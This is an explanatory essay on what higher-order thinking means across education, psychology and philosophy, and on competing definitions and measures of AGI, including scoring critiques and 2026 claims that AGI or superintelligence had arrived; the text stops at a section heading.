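# Will AI systems exceed human higher-order reasoning, and what would "higher-order thinking" mean for a machine?

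## What does "higher-order thinking" mean?

Higher-order thinking is an umbrella term for mental abilities that go beyond recalling a fact or following a routine. It has no agreed definition, and its meaning varies by discipline. Teachers use it to mean analysing, evaluating and creating. Psychologists who compare humans with other animals mean reasoning about relations between relations. Psychologists of memory mean metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. In research on social understanding, "order" is the number of mental states nested in a thought such as "Ann thinks that Bob believes the shop is shut". Philosophers of mind use "higher-order thought" for a thought about one of one's own mental states, and according to one theory, having such a thought about a mental state makes that state conscious.

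The machines in question are mostly language models. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends more on numerical weights tuned on examples than on rules a programmer wrote. Developers train it to predict text, then usually to follow instructions and solve tasks. A reasoning model is a language model with extra training to write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. Researchers measure these systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. A benchmark score is evidence only about the abilities its tasks require, and a machine can have one of the abilities above without the others.

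### Analysing, evaluating and creating

The educational sense comes from exam-setting. In 1949 Benjamin Bloom, an examinations official at the University of Chicago, began convening measurement specialists who wanted universities to share test questions and so needed a way to classify questions by what they tested. Their *Taxonomy of Educational Objectives* (1956) sorted the aims of teaching into six levels: knowledge, comprehension, application, analysis, synthesis and evaluation. Krathwohl, a member of the group, writes in *A Revision of Bloom's Taxonomy* (2002) that they assumed students had to master each level before the next. The term "higher order" came to refer to the top levels. *Higher Order Thinking Skills and Mathematics Education* (1986), a position paper for mathematics teachers in Alberta, uses it for analysis, synthesis and evaluation.

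A 2001 revision of Bloom's taxonomy changed the category names from nouns to verbs (remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate, create) and moved creating to the top. Analysing means breaking material into parts and working out how they relate to one another and to the whole. Evaluating means judging by criteria, and creating means putting elements together into something new and coherent. The revision also relaxed the strict order of complexity, since explaining something, which counts as understanding, can be more complex than executing a known procedure, which counts as applying.

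Krathwohl's classroom example is a unit on the taxes Britain imposed on its American colonies. Pupils remember what the Sugar and Stamp Acts contained, explain how the Acts affected different groups, write a persuasive editorial in the voice of a colonist, and then edit it. The editorial must include at least one supporting reason the class never covered, which prevents pupils from "creating" by just repeating the lesson.

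In *Education and Learning to Think* (1987), the psychologist Lauren Resnick said that higher-order thinking resists exact definition but that people can recognise it when it occurs, so she listed its features. Nobody can fully specify the path to an answer in advance or see all of it from any single point. Often there are several solutions, each with drawbacks. The thinker has to interpret, apply criteria that may conflict, cope with uncertainty and find structure in apparent disorder. The thinking takes effort, and the thinker has to regulate it without someone else dictating each step.

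Self-regulation is close to metacognition, and later educators grouped the two together. *Higher Order Thinking Skills*, by King, Goodson and Rohani, defines higher-order thinking to include critical, logical, reflective, metacognitive and creative thinking. *Definition and Assessment of the Higher-Order Cognitive Skills*, a NARST paper for science educators, describes an attempt to list the skills found in journals, textbooks and test manuals. The resulting list was long and "undoubtedly incomplete".

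A machine would show higher-order thinking in this sense by doing such work on new material, for example by finding the real flaw in an argument while leaving the sound steps alone, or by writing the colonist's editorial with a reason it did not copy. It is hard to check whether the material is new to the machine. Bloom's levels classify what a task requires of a student who has had certain lessons, but a language model's training data may include most of the public internet. An "analyse" question becomes a "remember" question if that data included a sample answer. A test of "higher-order thinking" can also leave out skills that the term covers. *Can OpenAI o1 outperform humans in higher-order cognitive thinking?* (Latif, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) lists metacognition among the higher-order skills, but metacognition is not one of the seven domains in which it tested the reasoning model o1-preview.

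### Relations between relations

Comparative psychology uses "higher-order" more narrowly. A first-order relation holds between things, as when two objects look alike, and a higher-order relation holds between relations. In *Darwin's mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue that many animals can learn about and act on relations they perceive, but only humans reason systematically about how one relation corresponds to another. They think this difference helps explain why only humans have language, logic and theories about unseen causes.

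The usual laboratory test is relational match-to-sample, which Christie and Gentner (2014) call the "gold standard" of the field. The experimenter shows a sample pair, AA, and two choices, BB and CD. Neither choice contains an A, so matching individual letters doesn't help. BB is the right choice because its two letters are identical, which is also the relation between the letters in AA. If the sample is EF, whose letters differ, the right choice is GH and the wrong one is JJ.

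Penn and colleagues think success here proves much less than it seems to. An animal could estimate how varied the sample is and then pick the choice with about the same variety, without comparing two relations. A standard measure of variety is Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each item type's share of the display. Sixteen identical icons have an entropy of 0, and sixteen different ones have an entropy of 4 bits. With only two icons, the difference shrinks from 4 bits to 1. An animal that relies on variety should therefore do worse on small displays, specifically on "different" trials, since two identical icons still have an entropy of 0.

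Fagot and colleagues found this pattern in 2001, in an experiment that Penn and colleagues describe. When the sample shrank from sixteen icons to two, the baboons fell to chance on "different" trials but did as well as before on "same" trials. The change made no significant difference to the human subjects. The experiment had only two subjects of each species, but in other experiments, pigeons and baboons also found simple same-different judgements much easier with sixteen items than with two.

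Machines can use the shortcut too. A program of a few lines that counts the distinct letters in each pair will choose BB every time, but nobody would say it understands analogy.

A harder test uses relations whose members have unequal roles. For example, a padlock is to a key as a tin can is to a can opener, because the second thing in each pair opens the first, even though a padlock looks nothing like a tin can. Gillan and colleagues reported in 1981 that a chimpanzee named Sarah could judge analogies of this kind, but no one has replicated the result. Later experiments with geometric shapes suggested that she was counting how many features changed within each pair, so that she treated a change of colour and shape as equivalent to a change of size and fill.

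A machine would show higher-order thinking if it chose the can and opener over a distractor that merely contains another padlock, did the same with deliberately unfamiliar objects and relations, and drew a new conclusion from the match. Skill at writing essays does not guarantee this ability. A system could write a competent editorial on the Stamp Act by drawing on the many that exist and still choose the distractor.

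Psychologists disagree about where the human ability comes from. Gentner and Christie (2008) accept that relational ability is central to human intelligence but give equal weight to language and other symbol systems, which let people express relations. Penn and colleagues think language and culture cannot fully explain the gap. Neither paper is about machines, but if Gentner and Christie are right, one might expect training on human language to give machines part of what apes lack. There is less reason to expect this if Penn and colleagues are right.

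### Monitoring and controlling one's own thinking

Nelson and Narens (1990) set out the standard model of metacognition in *Metamemory*, where they applied it to human memory. The model has two levels. At the object level, a person reads, recalls or calculates. The meta-level contains a model of that activity. In monitoring, information flows up from the object level and updates the model. In control, information flows down and starts, continues, changes or stops the activity. The object level has no model of the meta-level. Two department heads who discuss each other's departments therefore don't fit this arrangement, because neither is above the other.

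Koriat (2007), in *Metacognitive aspects of memory*, illustrates the levels with a student preparing for an exam, who reads and memorises while keeping track of how both are going. In Nelson and Narens's account, the student first decides how well they need to know the material for the exam. After studying an item, they judge how well they have learned it. If the judgement falls short of the target, they study it longer or change strategy, and repeat the cycle until the judgement meets the target.

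People are not very good at judging their own learning. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens report, college students told to study each item until they were sure they would get everything right in a later recall test recalled 49%. The students had only one study session per item, and Nelson and Narens note that results might differ with repeated study. Different kinds of self-judgement are also only weakly correlated: how easy an item looks beforehand, how well one thinks one has learnt it, and the feeling of knowing something one cannot currently recall. "Good metacognition" may therefore not be a single ability.

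Nelson and Narens treat what people report about their own minds as data to explain, much like an optician studying a telescope's distortions instead of trusting the view through it. This approach also suits machines. When a language model writes "let me double-check that", researchers can treat the sentence like any other output and test whether it accompanies better answers. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for comparing AI systems with people, defines metacognition by what a system can do, whatever the mechanism. It lists accurate confidence and noticing errors under monitoring, and correcting errors and choosing a suitable way to learn under control.

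Suppose a system attaches a probability to each answer. Its confidence is calibrated if about 80% of the answers marked "80%" are right, and likewise for other values. Calibration alone is too weak a test, because a system that gets 60% of questions right and marks every answer "60%" is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Confidence must also be higher when the answer is right. For control, the system must then act on low confidence by retrying, looking something up or declining to answer.

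A model can therefore be good at reasoning but bad at metacognition, or the reverse. It could solve most of a set of analogies and be as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. Another model might solve only one in ten but correctly identify which one it got right.

### Beliefs about beliefs

Theory of mind is the ability to reason about other people's mental states, such as their beliefs, desires and intentions. Its order is the number of mental states nested in one another. "Bob believes the key is in the drawer" is first-order, "Ann thinks that Bob believes the key is in the drawer" is second-order, and "Carl suspects that Ann thinks that Bob believes the key is in the drawer" is third-order.

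A short story shows what it takes to reason about what one person thinks another believes. Bob puts a key in a drawer and leaves the room. Ann moves the key to a shelf. Bob sees her do it through the window, but Ann does not notice him. Bob therefore believes the key is on the shelf, but Ann thinks he believes it is in the drawer. A system that always gave the key's true location would be right by luck about Bob's belief and wrong about what Ann thinks he believes.

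A machine capable of higher-order thinking should change its answers correctly when the facts of a story change. If Ann sees Bob at the window, she now thinks he believes the key is on the shelf. If a blind covers the window, Bob himself believes the key is in the drawer. These variations matter because stories about hidden and moved objects are common in psychology texts, and a language model may have learnt the usual answer from them.

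Burnell and colleagues place theory of mind under social cognition, separate from metacognition and analogical reasoning. Penn and colleagues would expect a closer connection in humans, since they trace people's ability to think about minds partly to their ability to reason about higher-order relations. Even if they are right, abilities that go together in people need not go together in a machine with a different origin. A simple program could keep a table of who saw which event and who saw whom watching, and use it to answer questions about the key at any depth of nesting. The same program could not solve the analogy involving padlocks and can openers, and it would not need to estimate its own reliability.

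### Awareness of one's own mental states

The philosopher David Rosenthal's higher-order thought theory, which he first published in 1986, is about consciousness. It starts from the common-sense observation that a mental state is not conscious if the person is wholly unaware of being in it. According to Rosenthal (2026), in *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, a state is made conscious by a further thought that one is in that state. For example, a person consciously sees red when they also have a thought that they are seeing red. This further thought is usually not conscious itself. It would be conscious only if the person had a third thought about it, and if every such thought had to be conscious, the series would never end.

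Rosenthal calls this awareness "plainly different from metacognition". A person can be aware of a thought without being able to assess it, and can also assess thoughts without being aware of them. For example, someone may give up on a problem and stop consciously thinking about it, only for the solution to come to mind later. This suggests to Rosenthal that something was checking the unconscious steps for relevance.

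No behavioural evidence now available would settle whether a machine has higher-order thoughts in this sense. Carruthers and Gennaro (2026), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, describe people with blindsight, who have lost part of the visual cortex and seem blind in a region of their visual field. When asked to guess what is there, they are remarkably accurate, and they can reach out and grasp objects in that region with roughly 80% or more of normal accuracy, all without conscious awareness. So skilled behaviour can evidently occur without the experience that usually accompanies it.

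Researchers studying people rely on testimony, such as a blindsighted person's report of seeing nothing. A language model's testimony is much weaker evidence, since it learnt to produce sentences about experience from humans describing theirs. Better evidence would have to be internal states that represent the system's other internal states as its own. Such states would establish consciousness only if the higher-order theory is correct, and it has serious rivals. Global workspace theory, for example, holds that a state is conscious when its content is available for processing throughout the system, with no higher-order awareness required.

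Rosenthal's theory also provides no scale on which a machine could outdo a person. If a system finds a sound proof that no mathematician could find, it has exceeded human reasoning at that task, whether or not any of its states were conscious.

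## What would count as general intelligence?

General intelligence is ability across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. It is separate from skill at any single task. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), Musser contrasts pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with roughly human breadth and level of ability. According to Burnell and colleagues, Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997, for systems that could do essentially any job that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001, and it became the title of a book edited by Ben Goertzel. Researchers still disagree about which tasks matter, which people a machine has to match, and whether to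 measure the skills it already has or how quickly it acquires new ones.

### Success in every computable environment

The most abstract definition is mathematical. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) starts from the informal idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions, and an environment is whatever responds to those actions. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible, so whoever designs the environment sets the goal by deciding what earns a reward.

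One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game in which someone tosses two coins and the player guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess wins the coins. If the coins are fair, exactly one head comes up half the time, so the best strategy is always to guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player notices after some rounds and changes the guess.

An agent's universal intelligence is its performance in all such environments, added up:

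Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent and μ is one environment.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate. It includes random ones, such as the coin game.
- V(π, μ) is the value, meaning the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment over all time. Legg and Hutter cap the total reward in each environment at 1, which saves them from having to decide how much less a late reward is worth than an early one.
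- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight. It halves with every extra bit, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one-millionth.

The weights have to be unequal because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. People asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, followed by 58.

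Since V is an expected reward, an agent's score depends on the quality of its choices rather than on luck. Suppose a player has won $10 twelve times in a row by saying "yes". Saying "yes" again is the intelligent choice, even if the questioner secretly plans to shoot anyone who says it a thirteenth time. Breadth matters too. If someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him, would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

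No one can calculate this score exactly. To find K(μ), one could try every program in order of length, but no general method can tell whether a given program will ever finish (the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936). So nobody can rule out, in general, that a shorter program would have worked. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) lists this as one of the definition's two major limitations, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) proposes a substitute that a computer can calculate.

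Even a perfect substitute would not show whether a current model is an AGI. The scale runs from the simplest reactive agents up to AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which gets the highest possible score, but it does not mark the human level. The weights also depend only on simplicity, so an environment that matters a great deal to people may carry almost no weight.

### Efficiency at learning new skills

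Developers can give a system high skill at a task by training it on enough examples or by building in the answer. François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill alone is therefore poor evidence of intelligence. He defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how efficiently a system turns its built-in knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks, taking into account how far those tasks differ from the ones it practised.

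For example, two programs might reach the same standard at an unfamiliar board game, one after ten games and the other after ten million. If they started with the same knowledge, the quick learner is more intelligent by Chollet's definition. If its programmers had built in a winning strategy, its quick progress would be little evidence of intelligence.

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to test this kind of learning. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small interactive games without instructions. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes them as a test of novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, does well at them. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

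That figure covers only what happened during the games. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher whom Musser interviewed, says a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet first, and should learn better than people do from far less reading. If a model's training counts as experience, the model is a very inefficient learner. It compares much better if training is treated as the counterpart of human evolution, which also took a long time and gave people a head start. Chollet's definition takes both experience and any head start into account, but it is hard to say how much of a person's or a model's ability comes from each.

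### Performance at the human level

Most other definitions take human ability as the standard. Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, place systems in a grid, with performance on one side and generality on the other. The model for this was the scale of levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists the performance levels as follows:

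- Level 0: no AI.
- Level 1, emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better.
- Level 2, competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
- Level 3, expert: at least the 90th percentile.
- Level 4, virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile. Morris and colleagues later renamed this level "exceptional".
- Level 5, superhuman: better than everyone.

The grid also separates narrow systems from general ones. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, performs at the virtuoso level but is narrow. A general system must be able to do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill. It qualifies by demonstrating that it can do these tasks, even if no one deploys it.

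Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, note that the systems of about 2024 reached only "emerging AGI" in this scheme. According to Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, the 2025 update of the paper kept them at that level. Todd defends the same rating for the models of early 2026. Those models could complete coding tasks of several hours at an expert level, but they were worse than almost all people at managing a project longer than a couple of days, dealing with someone trying to scam them, and learning from experience over more than about a week.

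Astra is newer than Todd's essay, so some of his examples may no longer hold. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. But a score like this doesn't show what percentage of skilled adults Astra would beat, so it can't justify moving Astra to the next level.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that generality is a matter of degree, while the grid allows only "narrow" and "general". They propose five degrees, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) raises a more basic objection to any "human-level" standard. People differ in education, culture and tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks or agreed limit on time and resources. Percentiles solve only part of this problem. "The 50th percentile of skilled adults" is clear enough for translation, but applying it to general intelligence requires deciding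 who counts as skilled at each of very many tasks. Todd still thinks skilled people are the right comparison, since employers don't hire people at random.

Other definitions set the bar at a different height:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, defines AGI as AI that is at least as good as humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.
- Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, also requires human reliability and resourcefulness, in a definition that *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes.
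- OpenAI's definition is economic: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

Todd says a system would meet OpenAI's definition only if employers preferred it to a person for almost any job, and that this had clearly not happened. This economic definition is the easiest of these to connect to consequences, but it is a poor guide to reasoning ability. A system could reason better than any scientist and still not meet the definition, because much valuable work is physical.

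### The abilities of a well-educated adult

Psychologists have studied general intelligence in people for over a century, but AI researchers have argued about it in machines largely without using that work, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. It defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and it bases its test on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model behind most modern intelligence tests.

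The theory comes largely from factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The top of its three layers is *g*, a general factor that reflects the tendency of people who do well on one kind of test to do well on others. The middle layer contains broad abilities such as reasoning and memory, and the bottom layer contains over 80 narrow ones. The psychologist Kevin McGrew lists sixteen broad abilities, including touch, smell and movement. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out the physical ones and use ten domains, each worth 10 points out of 100.

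| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, English usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning, theory of mind | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and updating information in attention | 2 | 4 |
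| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling fluently without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perceiving, generating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, voice, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The framework specifies tasks but has no fixed set of questions. Anyone can assess a model by hand and add whatever good tests exist at the time. This prevents developers from training on a fixed set, but it also means two assessors can disagree. Most of the questions are easy for people, such as what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete.

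*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) explains where GPT-5 lost its points. (Khoja also co-wrote the definition.) Many of its failures involve images and sound. It scored 70.8% on part of a spatial reasoning test, where people average 88.9%. On Raven's matrices, an intelligence test that involves completing visual patterns, the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given a written description of each puzzle instead of the picture. Khoja and Hiscott conclude that the remaining weakness in "reasoning" is probably mostly a weakness in perception. GPT-5 also gave false answers to more than 30% of the questions on a test of obscure facts, when it would often have been better to admit it didn't know.

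The zero for long-term memory storage has a different cause. Developers freeze a model's weights after training, so it learns nothing lasting from its conversations. It can work around this by consulting a long text in its context window, which Khoja and Hiscott call a "capability contortion". This helps within a session but is impractical over weeks or months, whereas a person can remember a colleague's preferences for that long without rereading every message.

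*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares types of AGI definition, agrees that the 2025 systems fail this definition because it requires parity across the whole profile. The paper also finds the definition ambiguous about whether performing when prompted is enough.

These scores are now old. The website of Hendrycks and colleagues lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still takes its figures from the same table. Todd guesses that GPT-5.4, with software to manage its work, would do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, but he doubts it would reach 100%. The 57% score is not an estimate for Astra or any other recent model.

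### Whether an average can measure generality

Critics say that adding up the scores hides what matters most, so a system with a total of 57% isn't necessarily just over halfway to AGI. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) considers a system that scores 90% for speed and 0% for memory storage. Its speed adds 9 points to the total, but he doubts that a system can be generally intelligent if it can't retain new information across sessions.

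Fourati (2025) states the objection mathematically in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*. An arithmetic mean lets strength in one domain make up for failure in another. A system that scores 90 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth has an arithmetic mean of 81. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 0. A system that scores 81 in all ten domains has a mean of 81 by either method.

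Fourati's final score combines the geometric mean with other averages that differ in an exponent p. To compute each average, he raises every score to the power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. The arithmetic mean has p = 1, the geometric mean p = 0 and the harmonic mean p = −1. The final score is the average result across all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-5 gets 58% with the arithmetic mean (he uses a figure one point higher than the table above), 16% with the geometric mean and 0% with the harmonic mean. Its final score is 24%, and GPT-4's is 7%.

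The 16% is odd because one of GPT-5's scores is zero, which should make its geometric mean 0. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with one-millionth. He says this value is too small to affect the proficiencies, but it has a large effect on the result. With the same GPT-5 scores, the geometric mean would be about 40% if he had used 1%, and about 8% if he had used one-billionth.

The result also depends on how the domains are divided. McGrew's list treats long-term storage and retrieval as a single ability. Merging the two domains in the table gives GPT-5 20% for the combined ability and raises its geometric mean, now over nine domains, from 0 to about 54%. The arithmetic mean rises only from 57% to 61%.

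Fourati's main point still holds despite these problems. Khoja and Hiscott themselves write that a system is arguably only as capable as its weakest link. One score is a reasonable summary of a person's abilities because they tend to rise and fall together, but a model can have full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage. Still, a failure in one ability doesn't always impair the others. Musser notes that people with brain damage can lose the ability to speak or understand words and still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. A measure that gave such a person zero for general intelligence would be a bad one. It seems better to report a score for each ability and then ask which gaps matter for a given purpose.

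### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

Burnell and colleagues take roughly this approach in their 2026 framework, which divides general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and inhibition. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight. They don't count speed as a faculty because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they want evaluators to measure it too.

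The evaluation has three stages. First, evaluators give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that no model has trained on them, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions, with the same instructions and tools. The sample should represent adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, the evaluators work out what percentage of the people the system beats in each faculty.

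A system below the human median in even one faculty has a significant weakness, however good it is elsewhere. A system above the median in all ten can match at least half the sample in each. Most people would fail this standard. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten, but they are related, so the true share is larger. The standard is easier in one respect than Morris and colleagues' "competent" level, because it compares the system with adults in general, not with people skilled at each task.

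The 2026 paper profiles only imaginary systems, because many of the necessary tests did not exist. In an announcement, Burnell and colleagues said the gaps in testing were largest for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Two of these areas, metacognition and social cognition, include abilities that psychologists describe as higher-order. Google offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests.

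Burnell and colleagues also recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. They admit this is awkward, because a model then becomes "more intelligent" when someone improves the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

### Is human intelligence general?

Yann LeCun, a former chief AI scientist at Meta, rejects an assumption behind most of these standards, that human intelligence is general. In December 2025 he said that it is highly specialised, and seems general to us only because we can't imagine the problems we are unable to solve. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis said that any practical system has to specialise to some degree, but that a brain could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

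LeCun answered with a counting argument. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible inputs, and 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort those inputs into "yes" and "no". The wiring of a whole brain takes perhaps 3 × 10¹⁵ bits to describe, so brains can carry out at most 2^(3 × 10¹⁵) of these sortings, a tiny fraction of the total.

LeCun's arithmetic is right, and it shows that people are not universal. But almost all of those sortings have no pattern, so the only way to specify one is to list the answer for every input, which no machine of realistic size could do either. Legg and Hutter's weights make such tasks count for almost nothing, for much the same reason. Hassabis's claim is therefore compatible with the arithmetic if "general" means able to learn a very wide range of tasks that have some structure. LeCun has a stronger case if he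 means that people learn some structured tasks well and others badly, and that a machine could have different strengths.

In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that current language models already have human-level general intelligence. No person is perfect or good at everything, they said, so it is unfair to require this of a machine. This is a good reply to anyone who cites a single silly mistake. It is less convincing against the zero for memory storage, because nearly everyone can retain new information from one week to the next.

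Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google goes further and says that AGI arrived with the first large language models. He told Musser that predicting the next word requires considerable knowledge of the world, and that mastery of language therefore makes an unlimited range of tasks possible. His definition separates generality from level of performance, as Morris and colleagues do, but it doesn't use human ability as the standard. AGI in this sense can be much worse than people at most things, so we can't infer from its arrival whether machines reason as well as we do.

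### Claims that AGI has arrived

In September 2026, after the release of Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said that "for me personally, I do think we're there". The AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal on the subject, noted that neither of them had specified a definition or a test, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted.

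The society compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed. It found evidence on several aspects of general intelligence, including 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Nobody had tested Astra directly on some of the other aspects. ARC Prize warns that a perfect score on its games would not prove that a system is an AGI. In his response to Huang, Marcus pointed to ten very different tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed. They had said that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality.

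The society also warned against adding together the achievements of different systems. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI published a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had formalised and checked it. The proof was therefore evidence about OpenAI's research, but it did not show that Astra could have discovered it.

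Goertzel told Musser that Astra did only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. This is one user's impression, and speed alone can be very useful. But his impression suggests why people who use the same model disagree about AGI. Some may judge it by the range of work it can do, and others by whether it produces original ideas.

### LeCun's driving objection

In November 2026 the debate turned to superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans, or large groups of experts, across nearly all cognitive work. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Two days later Elon Musk wrote that superintelligence had unequivocally arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) points out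 that Musk did not say which model he meant and offered no specific evidence in the post.

LeCun replied that it was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". He said that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions without human help (level-5 autonomy), although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours and developers have billions of hours of training data (NDTV, 2026). He added that no robot comes close to what an 8-year-old can do with no prior training.

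Some users of X, where LeCun posted this, disagreed. One wrote that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. This is a fair correction to the 20-hour figure, because a learner driver already knows how objects move, what a child near a road might do and how to read a sign. In Chollet's terms, LeCun counted the learner's driving experience but not their prior knowledge. The correction doesn't fully close the gap, though, because 17 years is about 150,000 hours, including sleep, which is still far less than billions.

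Another user said that superhuman self-driving cars already carry paying passengers. Waymo has published comparisons of its driverless taxis' crash rate with that of human drivers. Even if its cars are safer than people on the routes they serve, that is a narrower achievement than level 5. But level 5 is a demanding standard, since few 17-year-olds with 20 hours of practice can drive safely in all conditions.

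Driving seems to require intelligence even though it is physical. Turning a wheel and pressing a pedal are easy for a machine. The hard part is perceiving a scene, predicting what other people will do and reacting in time. Perception is one of Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties, and Hendrycks and colleagues score both visual processing and reaction time, although they exclude motor skills.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the Riemann proof. According to Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*, he thinks intelligence is no longer the main obstacle to AI surpassing people in other fields, and that AI still needs specialised knowledge, infrastructure and experimentation. Todd had already criticised a similar argument about AGI, that the raw intelligence exists and only needs the right software around it. Some of the gaps seemed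 to him to be in the skills themselves, and he thought a system nobody had built yet should not count anyway.

LeCun's objection is a good argument against Musk's claim, because "nearly all cognitive work" covers much more than proving theorems. It does not weaken the narrower claim that a machine has out-reasoned mathematicians at mathematics, because being unable to drive does not make a mathematician worse at mathematics.

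## When is a comparison between people and machines fair?

A test score records what a person or a machine did on one occasion, under particular conditions. A student can get a high mark by cheating, or panic and fail despite knowing the subject well. Machine scores can be misleadingly high or low too, so a machine that scores higher or lower than people doesn't necessarily reason better or worse than they do.

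Linguists and psychologists deal with this problem by separating competence from performance, a distinction Noam Chomsky drew in 1965. Competence is a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, and performance is what the speaker does with it on a given occasion. Many English speakers who know the grammar still stumble over "The key that the guard who the thief bribed dropped opened the safe" because they run out of working memory before the end.

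*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the distinction to machines, using lessons from research on infants and animals. Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. When they watch a puppet show, they stare longer at an object that floats than at one that rests on a surface, which suggests that they expect unsupported objects to fall.

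A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees may have the wrong vocal tract for English, so researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim with a human family and taught him sign language. He learnt some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it much harder to explain the difference by the vocal tract alone.

### Making the conditions equal

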